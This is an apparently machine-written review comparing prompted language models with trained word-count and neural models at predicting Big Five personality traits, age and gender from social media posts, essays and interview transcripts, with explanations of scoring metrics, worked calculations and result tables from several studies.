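# Prompted language models compared with trained word-based models at predicting personality, age and gender from text

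## The prediction task, the kinds of predictor and how they are scored

Automatic personality prediction means estimating a person's traits from what they have written or said. For most of the field's history, researchers trained models on the writing of people whose traits they had already measured. Since 2023, researchers have also asked general-purpose language models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 to predict traits without training them for the task, and have compared their answers with those of the older models. Some studies do the same for a writer's age and gender.

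*Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2025) includes excerpts from a Kent State University interview with a firefighter who has a wife and two sons. The firefighter calls the job a "challenging and amazing experience", mentions coping by talking to trusted people at work, and describes the delivery of a baby on an early-morning call as a good event. The task is to rate the firefighter's conscientiousness and neuroticism on a scale from 1 to 5. A language model can take the whole transcript and a question in plain English. A word-based model takes only the word counts and multiplies each by a weight learned from other people's transcripts.

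In many published comparisons, the prompted language model only equals the trained word-based model or does worse, though some recent work reports that it does as well or better. The comparison might reveal whether language models have a deeper model of people than word counters have, since one might expect a deeper model to predict people's traits better. A human reader of the interview sees someone who meets emergencies for a living and finds the work rewarding, while the tally contains one occurrence of "trust". Zhu and colleagues say the central promise of using language models is that they should get past surface vocabulary to subtler cues that depend on context.

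Modelling depth is the extent to which a predictor represents the author as a person, beyond direct associations between words and labels. A predictor with some depth could combine the firefighter's job, stories and way of coping into a picture of someone who stays composed, and so lower its estimate of neuroticism, even if no single word in the transcript was linked with neuroticism in its training data. A shallow predictor may still do well if anxious people use certain words reliably enough, while one with a detailed picture of the author may do badly because the text leaves out the trait being predicted. The usual scores measure only how closely predictions match labels, so any claim about depth needs a further argument.

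### The traits and their labels

The Big Five are five continuous personality traits. Gjurković, Karan and colleagues (2020) list them in *PANDORA Talks* as extraversion (outgoingness), agreeableness (care for social harmony), conscientiousness (orderliness and self-discipline), neuroticism (a tendency to experience distress) and openness to experience (appreciation for art and intellectual stimuli). Most people fall near the middle of each scale. Gjurković (2025) recounts in *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* that the scheme grew from the hypothesis that languages develop words for the differences between people that matter most socially, and from decades of statistical work on which self-descriptions go together.

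In most studies the correct answer is a self-report score from a questionnaire. People rate their agreement with statements about themselves, usually on a five-point scale, and the researcher averages the ratings for each trait. Questionnaires vary widely in length. The 518 interviewees in Zhu and colleagues' study answered the BFI-10, which has two items per trait, so each average can take only nine different values. The Facebook users in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (Peters and Matz, 2023) had answered 100 items. Noise in the labels limits how well any predictor can score. Age and gender labels have much less of this noise, since people know their own age and gender.

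### The predictors

A trained lexical model is a regression or classifier fit to text from labelled authors, with counts of words, phrases, word categories or topics as its inputs. In *Inferring Human Traits From Facebook Statuses*, Cutler and Kulis (2018) built one for 20 traits, including personality and gender, and published the words with the highest weights for each. Readers can therefore see which words most affect a prediction, which is much harder with a large language model.

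Embedding regression keeps the small trained model but changes its inputs. A language model converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Zhu and colleagues used an OpenAI model that produces 1,536 numbers per transcript. They trained a ridge regression on 80% of the data and tested it on the remaining 20%. Ridge regression is a linear regression that keeps its weights small to avoid memorising its examples. The vectors draw on the language model's general knowledge of language, but the regression learns how language relates to traits from the labelled people.

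A fine-tuned encoder is a language model whose weights (the numbers that training sets) were learned on general text and then adjusted to the task by further training on labelled authors. Encoders turn text into vectors and do not write replies. RoBERTa, from 2019, is a common choice. It can process only a limited length of text at once, so Zhu and colleagues cut each transcript into overlapping pieces and averaged the resulting vectors.

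Zero-shot prompting means instructing a language model to make a prediction without giving it labelled examples or changing its weights. Peters and Matz gave the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a prompt that begins "Rate the text on the Big Five personality dimensions" and asks for only a number from 1 to 5 for each trait. Because the models could take in only a limited amount of text at once, Peters and Matz supplied each user's Facebook statuses 20 at a time and averaged the ratings. They also ran every query three times and averaged the results.

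Other studies worded the prompt differently. Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Read Who You Are?*, asked GPT-3.5 about one trait at a time, with and without a description of the trait, and with the participant's letter before or after the instruction. Zhu and colleagues also tried chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model had to summarise the emotional tone of the interview, point to language linked to each trait and justify its scores. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, asked only for a 1 if the trait was present and a 0 if it was not. Their basic prompt for the smaller open models specified that the task was to judge the content of the text and not the person, because many models refuse requests that look like psychological assessments. A poor result with one wording does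 not rule out a better result with another.

### The recurring datasets

Four collections of text appear repeatedly in these comparisons. One of them, myPersonality, exists in two versions. The median lengths below come from Di Cursi and colleagues.

| Dataset | Texts | Length | Trait labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays (Pennebaker and King, 1999) | 2,467 stream-of-consciousness essays, one per student | Median 726 words | Usually high or low on each trait |
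| myPersonality, full | Facebook statuses of about 75,000 users | About 17 words per status | Continuous questionnaire scores |
| myPersonality, public sample | Statuses of about 250 users, merged by user | Median about 318 words | Continuous scores, also cut into high and low |
| PANDORA | Reddit comments; 1,608 users have Big Five labels | Median 25 words per text | Scores from online tests, on a scale up to 100 |
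| PAN 2015 | Tweets | At most 140 characters per tweet | Trait scores, which some studies cut at the median |

The myPersonality data came from a Facebook application through which users took personality tests and could donate their profiles to research. It exists as a full collection and a small public sample, which differ enough to mislead a casual reader. Peters and Matz used the full collection, with 200 statuses for each of 1,000 users, or roughly 3,400 words a person. The public sample has about a tenth of that for a typical user. The full collection has been closed to researchers since 2018, as Gjurković notes, so later studies often have to use the sample.

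The unit of prediction can also vary with PANDORA, which holds 17.6 million comments by 10,288 users, an average of about 1,700 each. A researcher can pool everything a user wrote or judge each comment alone. Di Cursi and colleagues used 14,221 separate texts, half of them 25 words or shorter. The personality labels come from various tests that users had taken on the internet and reported in their comments. Gjurković extracted the scores with pattern-matching software and manual checks, then converted them to a common scale. The data therefore include only people who take such tests and talk about them online. These people score higher than average on openness and lower on extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness.

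### Scoring a choice between high and low

When the labels are classes, the simplest score is accuracy, the share of correct answers. Accuracy means little unless it is compared with the majority-class baseline, the accuracy of giving everyone the most common label. *Is ChatGPT a Good Personality Recognizer?* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2023) includes such a baseline, assigning every test author the more common level of each trait in the training data. For conscientiousness in the Essays data, where the classes are nearly equal in size, this is right about 51% of the time. Di Cursi and colleagues labelled a trait "present" in the PANDORA data only when its score passed a high threshold, which left 2,512 texts by conscientious writers and 11,709 by others. Answering "absent" every time is then right in 82% of cases. An accuracy of 60% would therefore be modestly better than the baseline on Essays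 but far worse than it on PANDORA.

Macro F1 guards against this. For each class, precision is the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct, and recall is the share of the class's true members that the model finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the classes' F1 scores. Always answering "absent" on PANDORA gives an F1 of about 0.90 for the absent class and 0 for the present class, so the macro F1 is about 0.45.

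Even macro F1 can hide a predictor's bias toward one class. Suppose that 500 authors are high on a trait and 500 are low, and that a model correctly identifies 90% of the high group but only 30% of the low group. It labels 800 of the 1,000 authors high, with an accuracy of 60% and a macro F1 of 0.56. A model that correctly identifies 60% of each group has no such bias, yet its accuracy is the same and its macro F1 is only slightly higher, at 0.60. For this reason, Di Cursi and colleagues recommend reporting recall separately for each class.

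Chance-corrected agreement measures how much better a predictor does than chance. The usual measure, Cohen's kappa, is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the largest possible improvement on chance. The agreement expected by chance is calculated from how often each label and each answer occurs. With two equally common classes, an accuracy of 60% gives a kappa of (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.20. The constant answer on PANDORA gets a kappa of 0, even though its accuracy is 82%.

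All of these scores have a drawback when the underlying trait is continuous, because splitting the scale in two gives opposite labels to people just either side of the cutoff and the same label to people far apart on the same side.

### Scoring a number

Studies that keep the continuous scores mostly report two measures. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between the predicted and actual scores, in points on the original scale; for age, it would be in years. The correlation, r, measures how well predicted scores follow actual scores across people, from -1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. To calculate it, researchers convert each score to the number of standard deviations above or below the average of its own set, multiply each person's two converted scores, and average the products. Because the conversion removes each set's average and spread, a predictor can get both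 wrong without lowering its correlation.

If four people have self-reported agreeableness scores of 3.0, 3.5, 4.0 and 4.5, and a model predicts 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 and 3.5, the correlation is 1 even though every prediction is one point too low. A rule that predicts 3.75 for everyone would reduce the MAE from 1.0 to 0.5, which Zhu and colleagues would count as high precision, but it would not distinguish between the four people.

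In Peters and Matz's study, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both rated users too low on conscientiousness and agreeableness and too high on neuroticism, but their ratings still correlated with self-reports at .27 and .31 on average. On several traits the models' errors were larger for men than for women, though the correlations did not differ significantly between the two groups. Such a shift in scores matters little when the aim is to tell which of two people is more agreeable, but it would be a problem for a clinician comparing a single score with a fixed cut-off.

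A shift of this kind lowers kappa but not the correlation. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) tested GPT-4.1 Mini and two other language models on 555 interviews and found correlations of at most .27 and kappa below 0.10. The models also tended to predict moderate-to-high trait levels. This may explain part of the low agreement, but it can't explain all of it, because the correlations were weak too.

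How weak is easier to see with pairs of people. Pick two at random and ask which of them is higher on the trait. If actual and predicted scores follow a joint normal distribution, the chance that the predictor puts the pair in the right order is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

The two people's difference in actual score and their difference in predicted score also have correlation r, and the predicted order is right when both differences have the same sign. The differences behave like the shadows of a randomly pointing arrow on two directed lines at an angle θ, where cos θ = r. The shadows have opposite signs for a fraction θ/π of the arrow's possible directions. Subtracting that fraction from 1 gives the formula, which yields 50% at r = 0 and 100% at r = 1. Real questionnaire scores are only roughly normal and often tie, so the percentages are approximate.

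Peters and Matz found an average correlation of .29 across both models and all five traits. Dividing the arcsine of .29 by π gives about 0.094, and adding one half shows that the prompted models of 2023 would order about 59% of pairs correctly. For comparison, Peters and Matz cite a 2015 model that Park and colleagues trained on Facebook language. Its average correlation was .37, which corresponds to about 62% of pairs. At face value, the trained model orders about three more pairs in every hundred correctly, though the two figures come from different samples of users. Reaching 75% would require a correlation of about .71.

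## How the trained word-based models work and how accurate they are

Researchers usually use the trained model from *Automatic Personality Assessment Through Social Media Language* (Park, Schwartz and colleagues, 2014) as the benchmark. The paper came out online in 2014 and in print in 2015, so researchers often cite it as 2015.

Park and colleagues studied 71,556 users of the myPersonality application who were under 65, had shared their Facebook statuses, had written at least 1,000 words, and had given their age and gender. They had written 4,107 words each on average, their mean age was 23, and 63% were women. All had answered a Big Five questionnaire of 20 to 100 items. The researchers built the model on 66,732 of these people and tested it on the other 4,824, because a large model can fit chance patterns in its training data, which would inflate its score on the people it was trained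 on.

### From statuses to inputs

A program first splits each status into words, and counts emoticons, strings such as "!!!" and spellings such as "omg" as words too. It then looks for phrases of two or three words that occur much more often than chance would produce. The measure is pointwise mutual information, which for a two-word phrase is

log [ p(phrase) / (p(first word) × p(second word)) ].

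Suppose "happy" makes up one word in 1,000 and "birthday" one in 2,000. If people combined words at random, "happy birthday" would occur once in two million pairs of words. If it occurs once in 4,000 pairs, it is 500 times as common as chance would predict. The natural logarithm of 500 is about 6.2, which marks "happy birthday" as a real phrase.

Park and colleagues divided each person's count of each word or phrase by that person's total number of words, and dropped any word or phrase that fewer than 1% of people had used. Each of the remaining 24,530 words and phrases gave two inputs: how often the person used it and whether the person used it at all.

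They then added topics, which are clusters of words that tend to turn up in the same messages. The method, latent Dirichlet allocation, treats each status as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of probabilities over words. It adjusts both repeatedly until they account well for the statuses. Park and colleagues set the number of topics at 2,000. One of them contains "human", "spiritual", "compassion", "existence" and "universe". The method uses no information about who wrote a message or what that person is like. A person's score on a topic is

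p(topic | person) = Σ p(topic | word) × p(word | person),

with the sum running over all words. Someone who often writes "spiritual" and "existence" gets a high score on this topic without ever writing "universe". The score is itself a weighted sum of word frequencies, so topics mainly help by letting the regression treat related words as a group.

This makes 51,060 inputs, many of them irrelevant or redundant. For each trait, Park and colleagues removed the inputs that had little or no correlation with that trait. They then used principal components analysis, which replaces inputs that rise and fall together with a smaller number of combinations. If people who write "semester" also tend to write "midterm", one combination can cover much of both. This left 5,106 inputs for each trait.

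### Ridge regression

With so many inputs, ordinary regression would give large weights to coincidences. Ridge regression chooses an intercept b and weights w to minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − b − Σⱼ wⱼxᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ wⱼ²,

where yᵢ is person i's questionnaire score and xᵢⱼ is that person's value on input j. The first part is the squared error of the predictions. The second is a penalty that grows with the size of the weights, and λ sets how much it counts. Researchers usually choose λ by trying several values on training data that they left out of the fit.

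The effect is easiest to see with a single input. If x and y both have an average of zero, the best weight is

w = Σxy / (Σx² + λ).

If a common word has Σxy = 500 and Σx² = 1,000, and a rare one has Σxy = 5 and Σx² = 10, both get a weight of 0.5 without a penalty. With λ = 100, the common word's weight falls to 0.45 and the rare word's to 0.045. The rare word has much less influence on the prediction because its apparent link with the trait rests on much less evidence.

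The penalty also spreads weight over words that tend to occur together. If two words always occur equally often, putting a weight of 0.5 on each gives the same predictions as a weight of 1 on one, but reduces the penalty from λ to λ/2.

### A prediction by hand

This miniature model of extraversion uses four words and invented weights. Its predictions are in standard deviations above or below the average person, and its intercept is −0.10.

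| Word | Weight | User A, uses per 1,000 words | User B, uses per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| party | +0.10 | 3 | 0 |
| love | +0.02 | 10 | 5 |
| computer | −0.15 | 1 | 3 |
| probably | −0.05 | 2 | 4 |

User A scores 0.30 + 0.20 − 0.15 − 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.15, slightly above average. User B scores 0 + 0.10 − 0.45 − 0.20 − 0.10 = −0.65, clearly on the introverted side. The signs of the weights match Park and colleagues' findings about which words went with high and low predictions of extraversion.

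The full model is a weighted sum of its 51,060 original inputs, because both the components and the regression are linear. The word "party" therefore adds the same amount to a prediction whether the writer hosted a party or avoided one. Phrases such as "dinner with" capture a little context, but the model has no terms for interactions between words. Park and colleagues suggest that adding such interactions might improve accuracy.

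### Closed and open vocabularies

Before these models, most psychologists counted words in categories that people had drawn up in advance. The best-known tool is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), whose 2007 version has 64 categories, including articles, family and anger. Pennebaker and King used LIWC on student essays in 1999. *Too good to be true?* (van der Vegt, Kleinberg and Gill, 2020) reports that they found weak correlations, .16 between neuroticism and negative emotion words and .15 between extraversion and positive emotion words.

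A closed dictionary covers only the categories its makers thought of. LIWC has no category for parties, for example, although talk of parties is one of the clearest signs of extraversion on Facebook. In *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media*, Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013) measured how much this limits prediction. They trained models on three quarters of about 75,000 myPersonality users and tested them on the rest. One set of models used only LIWC categories, and another used words, phrases and topics taken from the users' statuses, which they call an open vocabulary. The table also includes results from Park and colleagues, who refined the method a year later. All figures except those for gender are correlations or, for Schwartz and colleagues, the square root of the share of variance explained, which is closely related.

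| Predicted | LIWC (Schwartz and colleagues) | Open vocabulary (Schwartz and colleagues) | Open vocabulary (Park and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .29 | .42 | .43 |
| Conscientiousness | .29 | .35 | .37 |
| Extraversion | .27 | .38 | .42 |
| Agreeableness | .25 | .31 | .35 |
| Neuroticism | .21 | .31 | .35 |
| Age | .65 | .84 | – |
| Gender (accuracy) | 78.4% | 91.9% | – |

Adding the LIWC categories to the full open vocabulary of words, phrases and topics changed none of Schwartz and colleagues' figures, so the categories contributed no further predictive information.

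However, the open-vocabulary method needs text from many people. When Schwartz and colleagues looked for words and phrases that men and women use differently, they found none that passed their significance test among 50 users, 7 among 500, 1,489 among 5,000 and 13,152 among 50,000. A researcher with a few hundred essays may therefore do better with LIWC.

### How good a correlation of .38 is

The average of Park and colleagues' five correlations is .38, close to the .37 that Peters and Matz cite for the model.

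The average was .41 among users who answered 100 questions and .34 among those who answered 20. Noise in the shorter questionnaire probably explains some of the difference. But users chose how many questions to answer, so the groups may also differ in other ways. Accuracy was also no higher for the 348 people who answered a 336-item questionnaire.

For 745 of the test users, Park and colleagues also had ratings by a Facebook friend. These ratings correlated with self-reports at .32 on average, compared with .39 for the model's predictions. They were a weak benchmark, since each friend answered only two questions per trait, and ratings by people who know someone well usually correlate with self-reports at .40 to .60 in other studies. Averaging the model's prediction with the friend's rating raised the correlation to .45, so each contained some information that the other lacked.

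The predictions were fairly stable. When Park and colleagues ran the model on people's statuses from two consecutive six-month periods, the two sets of predictions correlated at .70, within the usual range for repeated questionnaires. But the predictions correlated at only .38 with self-reports, which suggests that the model picks up lasting differences in how people write that have little to do with the trait, perhaps because of their age or interests.

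The predicted traits also overlap more than the traits measured by questionnaire. Agreeableness and conscientiousness correlated at .17 in the questionnaires but at .44 in the predictions. Park and colleagues suspect that this is because the same words count towards both traits. "Great" and "wonderful" go with high scores on both, and "damn" and "bullshit" go with low ones. A well-organised person who swears a lot would therefore tend to get too low a score for conscientiousness.

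Accuracy on the Essays data was lower. *A large-scale, in-depth analysis of developers' personalities in the Apache ecosystem* (Calefato, Lanubile and Vasilescu, 2019) lists a 2007 system by Mairesse and colleagues, which used LIWC and a second word database to classify the student essays as high or low on each trait. Its best accuracies ranged from 55% for extraversion to 62% for openness and averaged 57%.

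The arcsine formula for pairs makes this accuracy roughly comparable with the Facebook correlations. If a researcher splits actual and predicted scores at their medians, the same formula gives the share of people who fall on the same side of both medians. An accuracy of 57% then corresponds to a correlation of about .22, and Park and colleagues' correlation of .38 corresponds to an accuracy of about 62%. Results that look mediocre as percentages can therefore be close to the best that trained models had achieved.

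### Age and gender

Schwartz and colleagues' correlation of .84 for age corresponds to putting about 82% of pairs in the right order. In *Developing Age and Gender Predictive Lexica over Social Media*, Sap, Park and colleagues (2014) came very close to this using only single words. They published a list of the words and their weights, which anyone can apply as in the example above. The age weights come from a ridge regression on 72,874 Facebook users. The gender weights come from a linear support vector machine, a classifier based on the weighted sum that best separates two groups.

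On 1,000 new Facebook users, the predicted ages correlated at .835 with the actual ones and were off by 3.4 years on average, compared with 6.1 years for guessing the mean age for everyone. The predicted gender was correct for 91.7% of users, compared with 61.7% for always answering "female". Most Facebook users in the data were young, so Sap and colleagues also tested a sample with equal numbers of men and women in nearly every age band from 13 to 60. The age correlation in that sample was .80, and gender accuracy was 91.3%.

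The Facebook weights did worse on other kinds of writing. On blogs, accuracy for gender fell to 77.4%. The weights still ranked bloggers fairly well by age, with a correlation of .71, but the average error was 5.8 years, barely better than the 6.1 years from guessing the mean age for everyone. Training on Facebook and blogs together cut that error to 3.8 years, with almost no loss of accuracy on Facebook.

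### Less text

Sap and colleagues also cut down the number of messages per user, from an average of about 205.

| Messages per user | Age (correlation) | Gender (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| All | .831 | 91.9% |
| 100 | .820 | 90.1% |
| 20 | .688 | 79.6% |
| 5 | .454 | 63.5% |
| 1 | .156 | 55.4% |

Halving the text barely reduces accuracy, but gender accuracy is hardly above the majority-class baseline with five messages and below it with one. Part of the reason may be that the weights were fitted to text from people with at least 1,000 words each. In a 20-word status, every word that occurs has a frequency of at least 5%, far higher than most words reach in a long sample, so a single word can change the whole prediction.

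For personality, Arnoux, Xu and colleagues (2017) ran a similar test in *25 Tweets to Know You*, with 1,323 Twitter users who had answered a 50-item questionnaire. They compared ridge regression on LIWC categories, ridge regression on words and short phrases, and a new method. This method averages ready-made vectors for all the words in a person's tweets and feeds the result to a Gaussian process, a type of regression that can fit curves as well as straight lines. With all the tweets, the correlations averaged .24 for LIWC categories, .26 for words and phrases, and .33 for the new method.

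With 25 tweets, Arnoux and colleagues' word-vector method did as well as the better of the other two methods, LIWC and a word-and-phrase model, did with 200. Below about 75 tweets, or some 1,100 words, LIWC was more accurate than the word-and-phrase model. A short text contains few of the words that a word-and-phrase model has weights for, whereas categories and vectors let a model treat related words alike. But Arnoux and colleagues trained their word-and-phrase model on about 1,200 people at a time and kept only the most frequent words and phrases, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a model trained on 66,000 people would do.

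Van der Vegt and colleagues show how poor predictions can be with little text and few people. They asked 789 British adults to write a stream-of-consciousness text and an abusive text about a politician, each about 120 words long. For personality scores, a model given only the word count often beat models given much richer inputs. Word count was informative because people high in openness wrote more. The best age predictions were off by 9 years for the first text and 10 for the second, while guessing the average age for everyone would have been off by about 10. Gender predictions were right at best 70% of the time, in a sample that was 64% male.

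### Neural models trained for the task

A neural network that processes whole sentences might predict better than a word-count model, which ignores most word order. Lynn, Balasubramanian and Schwartz (2020) tested this in *Hierarchical Modeling for User Personality Prediction*. Their network processes each message word by word, then a person's messages in sequence. At both levels it learns attention weights, which make some words and messages count more than others. They trained it on 61,746 myPersonality users and tested it on the 1,943 people from Park and colleagues' test set who had answered 100 questions.

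Their correlations look much higher than Park and colleagues' only because they are corrected for noise in the measures. The correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of two reliabilities, here √(0.70 × 0.77), or about 0.73. Multiplying the corrected correlations by 0.73 returns them to the scale used so far.

| Model | Average correlation, corrected | Average correlation, uncorrected |
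|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression on averaged word vectors | .50 | .37 |
| Neural network with attention | .55 | .40 |
| Park and colleagues' ridge regression | .56 | .41 |
| Average of the last two models' predictions | .58 | .43 |

On its own, the network did no better overall than the ridge regression from six years earlier. It predicted neuroticism slightly better, agreeableness clearly worse and the other traits equally well. Lynn and colleagues also replaced the network's message vectors with ones from BERT, a general-purpose encoder, and the best version again averaged .55.

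Averaging the predictions of the network and the ridge regression improved accuracy on all five traits, but only slightly, from about 63 in 100 pairs of people ranked in the right order to 64. Lynn and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that the two models learn complementary information. That may be right, but averaging two predictors can also help because their random errors partly cancel.

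*Human Language Modeling* introduced a later model, HaRT, in 2022. HaRT is a large neural language model that carries a running summary of the author from one message to the next. Its developers trained it on messages from about 100,000 social media users, then fine-tuned it for several tasks, including predicting age and personality. They report that its results "meet or surpass" the best earlier ones on every task, so it may have only matched the earlier results on personality.

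## The view that prompted models show no added depth

Trained neural networks barely improved on the accuracy of Park and colleagues' word counts. If prompted language models do not improve on it either, one might conclude that they have no deeper picture of an author than a word counter has. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A predictor that represents authors more deeply than a word-count model does should predict their traits more accurately from the same text.
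2. Prompted language models do not predict traits more accurately than trained word-count models do.
3. Therefore, the accuracy of prompted models gives no sign that they represent authors more deeply.

This view is a reconstruction. The researchers who ran the comparisons mostly report accuracy and do not discuss depth. V Ganesan, Lal and colleagues (2023) lean toward the opposite view in *Systematic Evaluation of GPT-3 for Zero-Shot Personality Estimation*. They found GPT-3 less accurate than the word-count model, but still took its accuracy as reasonable evidence that it had encoded the language patterns that go with the traits.

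The conclusion leaves open whether prompted models have a rich picture of authors that these tests fail to bring out. Ruling that out would require assuming that a deeper model always predicts better. If it only tends to predict better, a failure to do so makes depth less likely but doesn't rule it out. Suppose that a deep model would beat the word-based model in 80% of comparisons and a shallow one in 30%. A shallow model is then 3.5 times as likely to fail, so a failure should lower the probability of depth from an initial 50% to about 22%. But if the texts are so short that even a deep model would win only 40% of the time, the same failure lowers it only to about 46%. Even several failures would be weak evidence if the texts were that short in every comparison.

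Comparisons with word-count models are the most relevant to this argument. A fine-tuned encoder takes account of word order and context, so a prompted model that predicts less accurately than one may do so only because it wasn't trained on labelled examples.

### GPT-3 and the ridge regression

V Ganesan and colleagues compared GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, with Park and colleagues' ridge regression. They started with 202 Americans who had shared their Facebook posts and answered a personality questionnaire with four items per trait. They kept only the 142 people with exactly 20 posts from the last year of data collection. Of these, 79% were women, and the median age was 37. The ridge model's training group was much younger, with a mean age of 23.

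They split each trait into high and low, reporting that they could get no meaningful insight into GPT-3's abilities otherwise. They then tried four prompts. The basic prompt only asked for a classification. The other three added, respectively, a textbook definition of the trait, a list of words that people high or low on the trait often use, and two questionnaire items, one describing someone high on the trait and one describing someone low on it. The scores are macro F1.

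| Predictor | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority class | .352 | .427 | .411 | .372 | .333 | .379 |
| Ridge model | .492 | .393 | .516 | .609 | .578 | .518 |
| GPT-3, basic | .329 | .385 | .521 | .435 | .333 | .400 |
| GPT-3, definition | .328 | .401 | .496 | .506 | .364 | .419 |
| GPT-3, word list | .366 | .457 | .445 | .544 | .393 | .441 |
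| GPT-3, questionnaire items | .342 | .521 | .569 | .488 | .349 | .454 |

Given the questionnaire items, GPT-3 did better than the ridge model on conscientiousness and extraversion and clearly worse on the other three traits. Neither lead is strong evidence of depth, because the ridge model scored below the majority-class baseline on conscientiousness, and V Ganesan and colleagues do not mark the difference on extraversion as statistically significant.

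Nor is the majority-class baseline a demanding one. If a share p of people belongs to the larger class, always naming that class gives a macro F1 of

p / (1 + p),

while tossing a coin for each person gives, on average,

1/2 × [ p / (p + 1/2) + (1 − p) / (3/2 − p) ].

When the classes are equal, the first formula gives .333 and the second .500. The baseline of .427 for conscientiousness implies that about 75% of the users were in one class, perhaps because many of them had the same score on such a short questionnaire. Coin tosses would score about .47 on that trait. Across the five traits they would average about .49, which is more than GPT-3 scored with any prompt and only slightly less than the ridge model's .518.

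GPT-3's answers may still have contained information. It rated far too many people high in openness and low in neuroticism, and a predictor that gives nearly everyone the same answer gets a low macro F1 even if its few exceptions are well chosen. The ridge model avoided this problem because V Ganesan and colleagues split its continuous predictions by quantile, which produces both high and low answers. Part of the ridge model's lead on openness and neuroticism may therefore come from where each predictor set the cutoff between high and low, rather than from how well it distinguished people.

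The effect of the prompts is hard to interpret. The word list came from Schwartz and colleagues' analysis of labelled Facebook users, so it gave GPT-3 a small part of what a trained model learns. It worked best for openness, agreeableness and neuroticism, while the questionnaire items worked best for the other two traits. The items' success surprised V Ganesan and colleagues, since GPT-3 had to connect abstract statements about a person with everyday posts. The choice of items made little difference, as the average stayed between .430 and .454 for all four combinations. But combining the definition, words and items in a single prompt lowered the average below that of the basic prompt.

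When V Ganesan and colleagues asked GPT-3 to choose between low, medium and high, its average score fell to .230, close to the majority-class score of .212. Some fall is inevitable, because random guessing among three equal classes scores only about .33. Ganesan and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 was not yet suited to fine-grained estimates, and therefore not to predicting continuous scores. Peters and Matz soon obtained informative ratings on a scale of 1 to 5 from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using ten times as many posts per person. The limit therefore seems to have applied to GPT-3, or to the prompts and short samples Ganesan and colleagues used, and not to prompted models in general.

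### Social words and emotional words

V Ganesan and colleagues also examined what kinds of language were associated with each model's errors. For extraversion, they compared the use of social words by users whom GPT-3 classified correctly and the ridge model did not with that of all other users. They concluded that GPT-3 captures social words better, probably because it represents each word in its context. For openness, they made a similar comparison for the users whom only GPT-3 misclassified, and linked these errors to emotional words.

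The finding about social words is the study's closest sign of depth. The ridge model takes almost no account of context, so GPT-3 would have a real advantage if it used context. But the role of context is a conjecture. Shuffling the words within each post could test it, since this would leave the word counts unchanged but should remove any advantage that depends on context. The groups were also small, because each contained only those of the 142 users on whom the two models differed in one direction.

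### What 142 people can establish

The accuracy of a predictor tested on 142 people has a standard error of about √(0.25/142), or 4 percentage points, so a predictor with a true accuracy of 55% could easily score between 47% and 63%. The difference between two predictors is even less certain. If, for about half of the people, exactly one predictor is right, the standard error of the difference is √(0.5/142), or about 6 points. A difference on one trait therefore has to reach about 12 points to be distinguishable from chance. Macro F1 has similar standard errors when the classes are nearly equal in size.

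The sample is therefore large enough to show that the ridge model did better on neuroticism, where it led by 23 points. GPT-3 led by 5 points on extraversion, but the sample is far too small to show which model is better on that trait. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points would have required about 1,600 people.

The ridge model's average lead of 6.4 points is borderline statistically significant. If the five traits were independent tests, the standard error would be about 2.7 points and the lead would be just large enough to be significant. But all five results come from the same 142 people, so they are not fully independent. On the other hand, V Ganesan and colleagues chose the best of four prompts using the same people they used to report its score, which probably inflated GPT-3's score slightly.

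The study was too small to detect a more realistic difference. Peters and Matz's prompted models trailed Park and colleagues' model by .08 in average correlation, and a correlation measured on 142 people has a margin of error of about ±.15. The study is some evidence that GPT-3 was no better than word counts, but it can't show how a newer model would compare.

### Transcripts of short videos

*Will Affective Computing Emerge from Foundation Models and General AI?* (Amin, Cambria and Schuller, 2023) provides the other direct comparison with word counts. The study used First Impressions, a collection of 15-second videos of people speaking. Observers had chosen which speaker in a pair of videos showed more of each trait, and a statistical model had turned the choices into scores from 0 to 1. Amin and colleagues split the scores at 0.5 and gave the predictors only the transcripts.

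Amin and colleagues trained three models on 6,000 transcripts. The simplest was a linear classifier that used weighted counts of the 10,000 most common words. The second averaged ready-made Word2Vec vectors, which represent each word by 300 numbers, and passed the result to a classifier. The third used RoBERTa to turn each transcript into a vector and trained a small neural network on the vectors. They call the third model fine-tuned in their conclusion, but they left RoBERTa's weights unchanged, so it is closer to embedding regression.

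ChatGPT had no programming interface at the time, so the researchers entered their questions by hand, at 25 to 35 an hour. They tested the version of 30 January 2023 on 509 transcripts. They asked for its "guess" of whether the speaker was low or high on each trait, because more direct questions often produced refusals. Every row of this table except the last gives accuracy in per cent. The last column is calculated from the class sizes that Amin and colleagues report.

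| Trait | ChatGPT | RoBERTa | Word2Vec | Word counts | Majority class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 46.6 | 66.0 | 65.2 | 59.7 | 65.4 |
| Conscientiousness | 57.4 | 63.7 | 62.7 | 55.6 | 56.2 |
| Extraversion | 55.2 | 66.0 | 59.9 | 55.2 | 58.0 |
| Agreeableness | 44.8 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 58.5 | 66.8 |
| Neuroticism | 47.2 | 62.1 | 56.8 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| Average accuracy | 50.2 | 65.0 | 62.4 | 57.0 | 60.0 |
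| Average recall of the two classes | 51.9 | 57.4 | 54.4 | 55.4 | 50.0 |

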